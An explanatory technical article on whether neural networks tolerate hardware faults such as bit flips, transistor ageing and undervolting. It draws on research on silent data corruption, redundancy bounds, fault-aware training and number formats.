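# Are neural networks inherently resilient to hardware faults? Why safety depends on the chip as well as the model

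## Hardware faults and the claim of built-in resilience

Fault tolerance is the ability of a system to keep working correctly when some of its parts fail. Many engineers believe that neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and language models, are naturally fault-tolerant. A network spreads what it has learned over millions or billions of numbers, and its answer usually depends on which of several scores is highest, so one wrong number should make little difference. Some designers of accelerators (chips built or used for neural network arithmetic) rely on this belief. *GAVINA* (2025) describes an accelerator that deliberately runs below its normal voltage, and reports up to 20 per cent better energy efficiency with a negligible loss of accuracy at its higher-precision settings. If the belief is wrong, a fault in a self-driving car's chip can cause a wrong decision on the road.

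### What a network computes, and where

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them and passes a new list to the next layer. The basic unit is the neuron, whose output Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, write as

y = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the list of inputs, w a list of weights, b a constant and σ a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The expression w·x means: multiply each input by its weight and add up the products. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while the network is in use. The outputs y, or activations, are new for every input.

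A layer has many neurons and often handles many inputs together, so the chip does all these sums as one matrix multiplication (GEMM). *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026) reports that this operation accounts for more than 99 per cent of the arithmetic in large language models. The last layer of an image classifier gives one score per category, and the highest score is the answer. The last layer of a language model gives a score to every word fragment that could come next.

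An accelerator such as a graphics processor (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) keeps the weights in a large memory. It continually copies portions of them to small, fast memories, and from there into registers, the storage cells next to the arithmetic units. The arithmetic units multiply pairs of numbers and add each product to a running total. The control logic fetches instructions, calculates memory addresses and distributes the work over thousands of parallel units.

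A fault in memory usually changes a weight or an activation, and a fault in an arithmetic unit corrupts a product or a sum. A fault in the control logic can send the program to the wrong instruction or the wrong data, which may corrupt far more than one number. Rech (2022) writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Automotive and Aerospace Applications* that one flipped bit in a GPU's register is likely to corrupt a single point in an intermediate image, while one in its scheduler is likely to alter thousands of parallel operations.

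### What makes a chip go wrong

A hardware fault is a physical defect or disturbance in a chip that can make it store or compute a wrong value. Stray particles are the best-known cause. Neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from the chip's packaging release electric charge in the silicon. *ITHICA* (2026), a paper on catching defects in processors, explains how that charge can collect at a transistor and flip a stored or computed bit. Engineers call the resulting wrong value a soft error because the chip itself is not damaged.

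Other faults are present in the silicon from the start or develop later. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manufacturing defects that factory testing misses, weak structures that fail early in service, and wear over the years. *ITHICA* adds design bugs, which, unlike the others, affect most or all chips in a batch.

Wear mostly shows itself as slowness. A transistor switches on when the voltage at its input passes a threshold, and years of electrical stress raise that threshold. In the approximation that Sarmadi and colleagues use, the delay of a transistor is proportional to

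1 / (V_dd − V_th)

with V_dd the supply voltage and V_th the threshold. They put the rise in the threshold at about 50 millivolts after ten years. Take a transistor with a threshold of 0.3 volts. At a supply of 0.8 volts, the extra 50 millivolts make it about 11 per cent slower; at 0.6 volts, 20 per cent slower. A chip works to a clock, and every signal has to arrive before the next tick. If the slowed signals along a path arrive late, the circuit picks up a wrong value. Designers therefore leave a safety margin in the clock speed, which costs performance from the first day.

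Low voltage also makes signals arrive late, even in a new chip. Lowering the voltage saves energy because switching power falls with the square of the voltage. However, *Faults That Fortify* (Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2026) explains that the probability of a fault rises exponentially as the voltage nears the lowest stable value. Heat adds to the risk because most ageing processes speed up exponentially with temperature.

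Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault, such as one caused by a particle strike, occurs once and vanishes. An intermittent fault comes and goes. *CHAOS* (2026), which presents a fault-simulation tool, gives the example of a loose solder joint that corrupts data only at certain temperatures or voltages. A permanent fault stays, as when a burnt-out transistor makes one logic gate give wrong results. Tyagi and colleagues, however, count intermittent faults as permanent because the defect behind them never goes away.

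A wrong value can outlast the fault that caused it. If a neutron flips a bit in a stored weight, the disturbance ends in an instant, but the network keeps using the wrong weight until something rewrites that memory cell.

### From fault to outcome

Many faults leave the program's output unchanged, and these are called masked faults. The program may overwrite the flipped bit before reading it, or the wrong number may lose its influence in a later step. A fault that ends in a crash, a hang or an error report is a detected unrecoverable error (DUE). The remaining outcome is silent data corruption (SDC), a wrong result with no error signal. *PHOENIX* (2026), on recovering from failures in language model training, points out that users notice neither masked faults nor SDCs, although only masked faults are harmless.

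For neural networks, SDCs need to be further divided into tolerable and critical ones, because a wrong output can still lead to the right decision. Suppose a classifier scores an image 4.1 for "pedestrian" and 2.0 for "shadow". A fault that lowers the first score to 3.9 is a tolerable SDC because the decision stays the same. If the score drops to 1.8, the classifier labels the pedestrian a shadow, and the SDC is critical. Which errors are tolerable depends on the task. For object detection, Rech classes a shift of some millimetres in an object's position as tolerable, but missing an object or detecting one that does not exist as critical.

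Engineers state the rate of such events in FIT ("failures in time"), the expected number of failures in one billion hours of operation. A chip with a rate of 100 FIT would fail on average once in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years. Sixteen thousand such chips, the number Tyagi and colleagues give for the training of the language model Llama 3 405B, would together average one failure every 26 days. A FIT figure is hard to interpret without knowing which outcome it counts, because the same chip running the same program has separate rates for DUEs, SDCs and critical SDCs, and the critical SDC rate is no higher than the SDC rate.

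The standard defence is the error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let memory correct or detect flipped bits. Server memory commonly adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Correcting the error masks the fault. If the memory detects an error but can't correct it, the result is a DUE, which is at least visible. Small devices often lack ECC. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) notes that accelerators in cars or medical implants often lack the energy and chip area for the strong codes that servers use.

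Error-correcting code (ECC) protects stored numbers but can't catch a faulty multiplication, because the memory computes correct check bits for the incorrect product and stores it as valid. *Detecting Soft Errors in Parallel Software with LLM-tuned Instruction Duplication* (2026) therefore leaves memory out of its tests and concentrates on arithmetic units, pipeline stages and the units that load and store data. Amazon's *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics* warns that ECC does not cover every block of an accelerator, and that finding an affected machine usually takes extensive diagnosis. In Rech's neutron-beam tests of a GPU, ECC cut the number of silent data corruptions by about a factor of ten, but most of the remaining ones were critical.

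### Three versions of the claim

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning*, give the usual reasons for thinking that neural networks are inherently resilient. Activation functions flatten many deviations, pooling layers (which keep, for example, only the largest of several neighbouring values) discard others, and an output that depends on the ranking of scores is insensitive to small changes in them. They add that these properties do not guarantee tolerance of hardware faults, and that accuracy varies substantially with where the faults lie.

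Tyagi and colleagues describe a similar "widely held intuition" about training, that it absorbs hardware errors because it is random by design, limits extreme updates and dilutes any one mistake among a vast number of others. They see some merit in this for occasional transient faults but doubt that it holds for faults that recur step after step. Meta (2025), drawing on experience in its own data centres, calls self-resilience "inadequate" in most realistic training scenarios.

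Part of the trouble is that "resilient" can mean at least three things:

1. Most random faults do no harm.
2. No single fault does serious harm.
3. Performance declines gradually as faults accumulate.

Let h(f) be the harm that a fault f does, such as the share of answers it changes. "Most random faults do no harm" is a claim about probability, meaning that h(f) is usually zero or close to it when f is chosen at random. "No single fault does serious harm" is a claim about the maximum, meaning that h(f) stays below some small bound for every possible f. The claim of gradual decline is that accuracy falls without a sudden drop as the number or rate of faults increases.

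Even plentiful evidence that most hardware faults are harmless cannot settle whether all of them are. Suppose a network has one billion weights of 16 bits each, for a total of 16 billion stored bits. Flipping any one of a thousand of these bits destroys the output, and flipping any of the others does no harm. A random flip then has a one in 16 million chance of destroying the output. A tester who flips ten thousand bits at random, one at a time, has less than one chance in a thousand of hitting a harmful one.

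Claims of gradual decline also need evidence, and averages can mislead. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) took a small network that reads handwritten digits and set a growing share of its weights to zero. In one version of the network, average accuracy fell from 98 per cent without faults to 70 per cent with 40 per cent of the weights gone, and to 12 per cent, barely above guessing, with 80 per cent gone. But with 40 per cent gone, the standard deviation over five runs was 31 percentage points, so accuracy depended heavily on which weights failed, and the average does not describe any particular network well. The faults were also mild, since a weight of zero drops out of the sum, whereas a flipped bit can turn a small weight into an enormous one. With enough faults, accuracy always reaches a floor. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance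 Approach for DNNs* (2025) found that above a certain rate of bit flips, the network does no better than random guessing.

### Faulty hardware and noisy inputs

A neural network that copes well with altered inputs does not necessarily tolerate hardware faults. Many networks can handle blurred or grainy images, and developers can train them to resist adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications*, a review that drew on 220 articles published between January 2019 and March 2024, distinguishes faults in the input data, in the software and in the hardware, and leaves adversarial attacks to the field of security.

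The reason is that image noise and hardware faults enter the network at different places. Noise in an image enters at the first layer and leaves the weights intact, as Liu and colleagues observe, so the network processes a slightly odd input with correct weights and arithmetic. A hardware fault can corrupt the weights, the activations of any layer, or the arithmetic. An error in the last layer has no later layers to dampen it, and it need not resemble the noise that the network met in training. Faults in control logic differ even more from image noise. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), which studies a commercial accelerator under electromagnetic pulses, notes that simulated flips in weights and activations cannot reproduce a flipped bit in a program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction.

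Improving a network's resistance to adversarial inputs can reduce its tolerance of hardware faults. When Dangarikar and Merkel trained their digit reader on adversarial images, it resisted attacks better but lost accuracy at lower fault rates than the ordinarily trained version, with a clear gap once more than 20 per cent of the weights had failed. They tested only one small network and the results varied widely between runs, so this is only a hint about the direction of the effect. Omidi and colleagues found a benefit in the opposite direction, as networks they trained on an undervolted GPU held up better against adversarial images. However, they ran the trained networks at normal voltage, so they did not test whether the networks tolerated faults in use.

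### A current disagreement

Omidi and colleagues also claim that neural networks are inherently tolerant, writing that they "tolerate low-level noise because of their distributed representations". Their evidence comes from a real chip. They set an NVIDIA RTX 3090 to the lowest voltage at which it stayed stable and had it multiply two arrays of numbers a billion times. Nearly all the flipped bits were in the part of each number that holds its fine precision, so the errors were tiny, and a trained network was almost as accurate at low voltage as at normal voltage.

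McCourt and colleagues dispute that ordinary training produces such tolerance. They trained thousands of language models, the largest with about a billion weights, and simulated a chip that drops random blocks of four elements from its matrix multiplications every time the model runs. Conventionally trained models were "strikingly fragile". They deteriorated as soon as the fault rate rose above zero, and at high enough rates, models trained on more data could do worse than those trained on less. Models trained under the same faults lost almost none of their capacity until the fault rate exceeded the rate used in training.

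The two experiments do not directly contradict each other. Omidi and colleagues tested small image classifiers against tiny errors, at a setting chosen so that the GPU would not fail outright. Their result supports the claim that most faults of that size do no harm. Other timing faults can do more damage. In circuit simulations by Sarmadi and colleagues, moderate ageing at 0.6 volts caused a 50 per cent drop in classification accuracy. McCourt and colleagues applied a steady rate of faults, so their results are relevant to gradual decline but offer little evidence about a single particle strike. They do cast doubt on whether resilience is inherent, because the conventionally trained models broke down even though the simulated chip detected each error and replaced it with a dropped connection, which is less harmful than an arbitrary wrong number.

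## What redundancy in a network can and cannot guarantee

The belief that neural networks are inherently resilient is older than deep learning and came from a comparison with the brain, where cells die without any apparent loss of function. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) describes how engineers applied the same principle to artificial networks by analogy. SpiNNaker, a brain-simulation computer with a planned 50,000 chips, drops messages it can't forward.

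### Distributed memories

A more specific argument came from physics. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a memory that recovers a whole pattern from part of it. Each of its N neurons is either on (1) or off (0). A neuron repeatedly adds up the signals from the others and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold, until the network settles. The strength of the connection between neurons i and j is

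T_ij = Σ_s (2V_i^s − 1)(2V_j^s − 1)

where V_i^s is the state of neuron i in stored pattern s. Each pattern adds 1 to the connection if the two neurons have the same state in it, and subtracts 1 if they differ. Every connection therefore carries a trace of every pattern, and none carries a whole pattern.

In a Hopfield network with 100 neurons and ten stored patterns, the pattern the network is currently in contributes about 50 to each neuron's summed input, with the sign that keeps the neuron in its correct state. The other nine patterns contribute random interference, typically about 21. Cutting one connection changes the sum by at most 10 and usually by far less, so it rarely flips the neuron. Hopfield concluded that the memory is "only weakly sensitive" to the failure of individual devices. He also tried replacing every connection strength with its sign, +1 or −1, and the network could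 still hold almost two thirds as many patterns at the same error rate.

The margin shrinks as the network stores more patterns. With 15 patterns in 100 neurons, about half drifted to something quite different, even though no part had failed.

*The capacity of associative memories with malfunctioning neurons* supports Hopfield's view with a formula for very large memories. If a fraction α of the neurons malfunction, the number of patterns that the network can reliably recall falls to (1 − α)² of its original value. The network keeps 81 per cent of its capacity when a tenth of its neurons are faulty, and 25 per cent when half are faulty.

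Spaaenenburg (1989), in the proceedings of Britain's Institution of Electrical Engineers, was more sceptical about the same type of memory. After examining hardware limitations and fabrication faults, Spaaenenburg concluded that neural structures are "not by definition fault tolerant". Their tolerance depended strongly on the kind of information stored and on the fault model, which is the assumed form of the error. Hopfield's calculations used random patterns, whose interference tends to cancel out, but real data often contain similar patterns, whose interference can add up.

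An experiment from the same year shows that a network's resilience depends on the type of fault. Carter, Rudolph and Nucci (1989), in *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, studied an early type of network that adds up several stored weights for each input. They varied how far the network generalised, meaning how much it carried over from one input to similar ones. More generalisation made the network less sensitive to lost weights but more sensitive to weights stuck at an extreme value (saturated weights). A likely reason is that generalising further spreads each output over more weights. Each weight is then smaller, so losing one matters less, but a weight stuck at its maximum is as large as before and affects more inputs.

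Other early results also conflict. Kulakov and colleagues cite one study in which a Hopfield network survived losing up to 40 per cent of its units, and another in which multilayer networks did not always tolerate losing processing elements. *Limits to the fault-tolerance of a feedforward neural network with learning*, which used character recognition as its example, concludes that fault tolerance is "not self-evident" and that a suitable learning scheme has to activate it.

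Distributed storage also makes errors harder to confine. Conventional fault-tolerant designs confine an error to the part where it arose. Piuri (2001) points out in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks* that this doesn't work in the usual way in a neural network, because an error in one neuron or weight affects the whole computation, although it generally doesn't destroy any part of it completely. In his simulations, even single errors noticeably affected the results.

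### Complete and partial fault tolerance

Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "resilient". Phatak and Koren (1995), in *Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets*, call fault tolerance complete if the network gives the right answer whichever single fault occurs, and partial if the network does so for only some of the possible faults and inputs.

Phatak and Koren studied permanent faults that leave a part stuck at a fixed value. They took a trained network and copied its hidden units, the neurons between input and output, so that each output neuron added up signals from several identical units, as a kind of vote. Suppose the correct signal is +1 and a faulty unit is stuck at −1. With two identical units, the signals add up to zero, which doesn't indicate either value. With three, the two correct signals outweigh the wrong one and the sum is still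 +1.

Their general result is consistent with this simple case. No feedforward network, one in which signals run only from input to output, can tolerate all single faults with less than threefold redundancy. In their simulations, complete tolerance usually required much more. They concluded that for most networks the best way to achieve complete tolerance is the conventional method of running three copies of the whole network and taking a majority vote.

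They also found evidence for the popular view. Their networks had good partial tolerance without any added copies, and the first round of copying improved it more than any later round. Testing every link in a large network would take too long, so they measured partial tolerance by testing a small random fraction of the links. The estimates were very close to the results of exhaustive testing, and they became more accurate as the network grew, even with the fraction held fixed. Random testing works for partial tolerance because partial tolerance is an average, but it can't establish complete tolerance.

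Bolt (1991), in *Operational fault tolerance of the ADAM neural network system*, also compared neural fault tolerance with conventional replication. Bolt injected single and combined faults into ADAM, a distributed memory, and concluded that it tolerated them in much the same way as a system with N-modular redundancy, where N copies of a part do the same job.

### How many neurons can a layer lose?

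Exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible when several parts can fail together. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) describes a hypothetical chip with 150 neurons on a satellite, where radiation may destroy 50 of them over ten years. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways to lose 50 of the 150 neurons, and a tester would have to try each one on every possible input.

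El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, instead derive a guarantee from the network's weights. Consider a network with one hidden layer, whose output is the weighted sum

F = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_N y_N

Each neuron's output y lies between 0 and 1. The sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at both ends, ensures this. Let w be the size of the largest weight, ignoring its sign. A dead neuron outputs 0, so its term disappears from the sum. Because y is at most 1, the missing term is no larger than w. If f neurons die, the output therefore shifts by at most

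f × w

Suppose that the task allows an error of ε and that the intact network's error never exceeds ε′. The difference ε − ε′ is the slack. The damaged network stays within the allowed error as long as

f ≤ (ε − ε′) / w

With a slack of 0.1 and a largest weight of 0.02, the network can lose any five neurons (0.1 / 0.02 = 5), whatever the input. Losing six could shift the output by 0.12, which is more than the slack.

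El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that the bound is tight, so no one can improve it without further assumptions. In the worst case, the dead neurons all have the largest weight and would have produced outputs close to 1. The intact network's error is also at its limit, in the same direction as the shift caused by losing those neurons.

The number of neurons does not appear in the formula. A layer whose largest weight is 0.02 is guaranteed to tolerate five dead neurons, whether it has one hundred neurons or ten thousand. Adding neurons raises this number only if the network divides its work among them so that the largest weight becomes smaller.

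The bound is less strict for random losses. El Mhamdi and colleagues bound the expected error by replacing the largest weight with the mean size of the weights. If the mean is 0.005, the layer can lose twenty random neurons before the expected shift could reach a slack of 0.1. An unlucky set of twenty could still shift the output by as much as 0.4.

### Where the bound fails

The bound applies only when a failed neuron outputs zero. If it sends arbitrary values instead, engineers call the failure a Byzantine fault. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that no network can tolerate even one Byzantine neuron if there is no limit on the values it can send. In the example above, a neuron that outputs 1,000 instead of 0 shifts the result by 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, which is two hundred times the slack. No number of healthy neurons can make up for this, because the wrong value can always be larger.

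El Mhamdi and Guerraoui recover a guarantee by assuming that no connection can carry a value larger than some constant C. Under this assumption, f faulty neurons in a single layer shift the output by at most f × w × C. They base the assumption on biology, where a synapse can carry only a limited charge. In a digital chip, the only built-in limit is the largest value the number format can represent, which may be enormous.

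The guarantee also depends on the activation function. Many modern networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU neuron has no fixed maximum output, so even a working one may contribute far more than w to the sum, and losing it may cause a larger error. The bound must then use a different maximum for each network, which depends on the range of that network's inputs.

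ReLU also passes large errors on, while a sigmoid limits them. El Mhamdi and colleagues tested this on random networks with four layers of four neurons. As they made the activation function steeper, the error from dead neurons kept growing in the ReLU networks but levelled off in the sigmoid networks. The error in the ReLU networks also varied greatly between inputs. For the most damaging choice of dead neurons, the worst input gave an error about a hundred times the average over all inputs.

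In a network with several layers, an error can grow on the way to the output. Suppose that one neuron's output is wrong by e. Each neuron in the next layer receives an error of at most w × e, and its activation function multiplies this by at most K, the steepest slope of the function. If the next layer has N neurons, the total error leaving it can be as large as

N × K × w × e

Each further layer multiplies the possible error by N × K × w. With 100 neurons per layer, a largest weight of 0.02 and ReLU, for which K is 1, the factor is 2, so after ten layers the possible error is 1,024 times its original size. With a standard sigmoid, K is 1/4, so the factor is 0.5 and the possible error halves at every layer. Real errors usually grow less than this bound permits, because weights differ in size and sign and many contributions cancel out. Even so, depth can either dampen or amplify a fault, and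 adding neurons to a layer can increase the worst-case error if the weights don't shrink.

### Random failures instead of the worst case

Such worst cases may be extremely rare. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) therefore ask how likely a harmful combination of failures is in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*. They call a network (ε, δ)-fault tolerant if the probability that failures raise its loss (the measure of error that training minimises) by ε or more is at most δ. A buyer could require at most a one-in-a-million chance that failures raise the loss by 0.01 or more.

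Even estimating the average effect of random failures is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every network. To make the problem manageable, El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume the following:

- Each neuron fails independently, with a probability of no more than about one in a thousand, and then outputs zero.
- Every layer has at least about a hundred neurons.
- The network is smooth. As its layers widen, it approaches a "continuous limit" in which neighbouring neurons compute similar things and no single neuron has much influence.

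Under these conditions, the effect of several failures is close to the sum of their separate effects. Computing the mean and variance of the output error then takes about as long as one ordinary run of the network. With a standard inequality, the mean and variance give an upper limit on the probability of a large error. As the layers widen, the mean error stays roughly constant, but the variance falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of neurons in the layer.

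Two extreme cases from their paper show why the third assumption matters. One network averages the signals of 1,000 neurons, each equal to 1. The other also has 1,000 neurons but uses only one of them. Both output 1 when intact. If each neuron fails with a probability of one in a thousand, failures lower the output of both networks by 0.001 on average, but the risk of a large error is very different. The averaging network's output falls by more than 0.01 only if at least eleven neurons fail, which has a probability of about one in 100 million. The other network loses its entire output with a probability of one in a thousand.

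A narrow layer creates a similar weakness in an otherwise wide network, because it becomes a single point of failure. By this analysis, a network with a fixed total number of neurons is therefore more resilient when its layers have balanced widths.

In experiments with networks that read handwritten digits, the variance fell as 1/n, as the theory predicted. However, their training included extra terms that encourage smoothness, which ordinary training does not include. The mathematical approximation behind the result also fails for ReLU, whose graph has a sharp corner at zero.

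The analysis also makes the strong assumption that errors occur independently. It is meant for neuromorphic hardware, chips in which each neuron is a separate physical circuit. On a GPU, the same arithmetic unit computes parts of many neurons, and one fault in a scheduler can corrupt thousands of operations at once, so the probability of eleven simultaneous errors is far higher than one in 100 million.

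### Why spare parameters are not redundancy

Modern networks usually have many more parameters than their task requires. *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* (2019) attributes some inherent fault tolerance to this over-parameterisation. Some surplus is necessary for fault tolerance because, as El Mhamdi and Guerraoui note, a network with the smallest possible number of neurons for its task can't lose any of them. But a surplus helps only if the remaining parts can do the work of the missing ones.

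Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error of the complete network, and never measures the error with a part missing. Consider two neurons that both output 1 and whose weighted sum should also be 1. One neuron would be enough, so the network has a spare. The table compares three pairs of weights that fit the task perfectly. Its last column gives the average squared error if each neuron has an independent 10 per cent chance of dying.

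| Weights | Output with both neurons | Output if the first dies | Output if the second dies | Average squared error with random deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.055 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 and −9 | 1 | −9 | 10 | 16.3 |

Training that evaluates only the complete network does not favour any row over another. With weights of 10 and −9, the two-neuron network is more fragile than a single neuron with a weight of 1, because each neuron cancels most of the other's signal. Many training methods add a penalty for large weights, which favours the even split in this example, but the penalty serves other purposes and does not guarantee resilience to failures.

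Kulakov and colleagues report a related argument by von Seelen and Mallot that redundancy is not the same as reserve capacity. A network may use all its resources to balance accuracy against computing time, leaving none in reserve.

Ordinary training provides some protection against small errors. Training can continue to improve a network while small changes to the weights would still reduce the average loss, so once it has converged, the effects of such changes roughly cancel out on average. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use this to explain why rare neuron failures leave the average loss of a trained network almost unchanged. This is the best theoretical argument for inherent tolerance, but it covers only small errors and concerns an average over inputs and failures, so individual failures may still do harm.

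### What dropout and injected faults change

Dropout is a training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. In the table, ordinary training considers only the output with both neurons working, whereas dropout tries to reduce the average error in the last column. It would therefore favour the even split. In general, ordinary training minimises

L(W)

the loss L of the intact network with weights W, while dropout minimises

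E_D [L(W, D)]

the average loss over random sets D of missing neurons. Tolerance of missing neurons thus becomes part of what the network learns. Kulakov and colleagues give the same reason for the benefit of faults during learning, which spread information more evenly over the weights and leave fewer connections with an outsized influence. When El Mhamdi and colleagues removed neurons from small digit readers, those trained with dropout had smaller errors.

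Training with injected faults extends this idea to other kinds of error. The designer replaces the missing neurons in D with another fault model, such as flipped bits or weights stuck at an extreme value. The network then learns to tolerate faults of that kind and frequency, as the language models of McCourt and colleagues did.

A network can also be retrained after a permanent fault appears. Piuri tried this in simulation and found that it reduced the error but did not eliminate it. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui add that a critical system can't stop for more training while it is in use.

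None of these methods guarantees that the network will survive every fault. A network that has learned to work without some of its neurons has not necessarily learned to handle a neuron that outputs 1,000. Rare faults also have little effect on the average loss, which is what training reduces. If a certain bit flip has a probability of one in 16 million and raises the loss by 100, it adds only about 0.000006 to the average, so training does almost nothing to protect the network against it.

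## How a single wrong number fades or changes the answer

Whether one wrong number changes a network's answer depends mainly on how large the error is and how the later layers process it. Researchers have studied this most closely in image classifiers, where it is easy to check whether the predicted category changed.

### Where errors disappear

Most of the classifiers in these studies are convolutional networks. They slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each patch matches each filter. A filter is a grid of weights, for example 3 × 3. Each filter's results form another grid, called a channel, and later layers apply further filters to these channels. Suppose a particle strike corrupts one number in an early layer.

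ReLU may remove the error at once. If a neuron's sum should be −0.8 and the fault changes it to −0.3 or −1,000, the output is still zero. If the sum should be 2 and the fault changes it to −1,000, the neuron outputs 0 instead of 2, so the error shrinks from 1,002 to 2. But if the fault changes the sum to +1,000, ReLU passes the whole error on.

Other activation functions let different errors through. In *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators*, Salami, Unsal and Cristal (2018) simulated faults in the circuit of an accelerator that reads handwritten digits. The faults caused fewer mistakes with a sigmoid than with a function that rises in a straight line up to a maximum. They attribute the difference to the many values near zero, which the sigmoid compresses more strongly.

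A pooling layer often comes next. Suppose it keeps the largest of the values 0.4, 0.9, 1.2 and 3.0. If a fault changes the 0.4 to 2.5, the result is still 3.0. If the fault changes it to 50, the layer outputs 50 instead of 3.0.

Some networks also have normalisation layers, which rescale the activations. Local response normalisation, which older classifiers such as AlexNet use, divides each activation by an amount that grows with the activations at the same position in neighbouring channels. One version turns an activation a into

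a / (2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75

where S is the sum of the squares of a and its neighbours. An activation of one million comes out as about 1. The neighbours suffer, however, because the formula divides them by a million too. Batch normalisation, which is more common in newer classifiers, offers no such protection. Once training is over, it rescales every value by constants, so an activation that is a million times too large stays far too large.

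The last safeguard is the ranking of the scores. In the earlier example, "pedestrian" scored 4.1 and "shadow" 2.0, a margin of 2.1. The label changes to "shadow" only if the fault raises that score relative to "pedestrian" by more than 2.1. An error that raises all scores equally leaves the label unchanged. The margin is smaller for images that are ambiguous to the network, so a smaller error can change their labels.

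### How one error reaches many numbers

A convolution uses each number many times. With 3 × 3 filters and 64 output channels, one wrong activation enters 9 × 64 = 576 sums in the next layer. After a second such layer, the error can cover a 5 × 5 area in all 64 channels, or 1,600 numbers.

A wrong weight spreads further than a wrong activation. A filter that produces a 224 × 224 grid of results uses each of its weights at all 50,176 positions, so a single wrong weight can disturb the entire grid. Unlike a wrong activation, it also persists from one image to the next.

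Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Ares*, flipped random bits in six networks to find the highest error rate that left accuracy unchanged. In the two largest image classifiers, the activations tolerated error rates up to 50 times higher than the weights did. The researchers attributed this to the reuse of weights. They ran these tests in software and also compared the method with a real accelerator chip, whose memory they made unreliable by lowering its voltage. The simulated and measured results differed by 12 per cent on average.

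### The effect of the flipped bit

The size of the initial error depends on which bit flips. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number e, and 23 fraction bits that encode a fraction f between 0 and 1. Its value is normally

(−1)^s × (1 + f) × 2^(e − 127)

For a weight of 0.5, s and f are zero and e is 126, which is 01111110 in binary. The table shows how some single-bit flips change the weight.

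| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping the highest exponent bit raises e from 126 to 254, which multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. The other 31 possible flips all leave the weight between −0.5 and 1. If the network works with any value in that range, 31 of the 32 possible flips are harmless, and the remaining one may ruin the output.

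In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) derive general limits for such errors. Flipping the sign bit changes a number x by 2|x|, flipping a fraction bit changes it by at most half of |x|, and flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 changes it by at most |x|. Only flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 can cause an error many times larger than the number itself. Their analysis uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the same eight exponent bits as a 32-bit float but only seven fraction bits. Flipping the top exponent bit does the same damage in both formats, but a random flip is twice as likely to hit that bit in bfloat16 because the number has half as many bits.

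The same bit flip can be disastrous in one number and harmless in another. The top exponent bit is 0 in numbers with a magnitude below 2 and 1 in all others. Flipping it turns 0.001 into about 3.4 × 10³⁵, but turns 3 into nearly zero. An exact zero, which ReLU often produces, becomes 2.

In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) observed this dependence in ResNet8, a small image classifier. Flipping a given bit in one layer barely affected accuracy when the activation was in some ranges, but reduced it sharply in others. ResNet8 is small enough that they could inject all 9.4 million possible faults of this kind. By grouping the activations by value, they could estimate the failure rates from about 35,000 injections, with errors below one percentage point.

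### Number formats

Many deployed networks store their weights as 8-bit integers. Each integer counts steps of a fixed size, called the scale. With a scale of 0.01, the number 50 stands for a weight of 0.5. The usual encoding, two's complement, covers −128 to 127 and gives the top bit a value of −128. Flipping that bit turns 50 into −78, and the weight becomes −0.78. No single bit flip can change this weight by more than 128 steps, or 1.28.

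This limit applies only to the stored weight. Chips usually add up the products of 8-bit numbers in 32-bit integers, where flipping the top bit changes the sum by about two billion. The damage depends on whether the chip clips the sum when converting it back to eight bits.

Li, Hari and colleagues found in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* that the number format mattered more than the choice of network. They published the original study in 2017 and reviewed it in 2025. They simulated an accelerator running four image classifiers in six number formats, and injected 3,000 random bit flips into each hardware component, one per run. A 32-bit format with 21 bits for the range of the numbers and 10 for their precision had 260 times the SDC rate of one with 5 and 26, because a flipped bit can create a much larger value when the range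 is wide. Most of the errors that changed the answer made an activation much too large.

A narrower range helped in *Ares* too, where Reagen and colleagues used fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of bits before and after the binary point. Some of their networks had more range than they needed. Cutting the bits before the point from three to two and removing surplus fraction bits let one digit-recognition network tolerate ten times the error rate.

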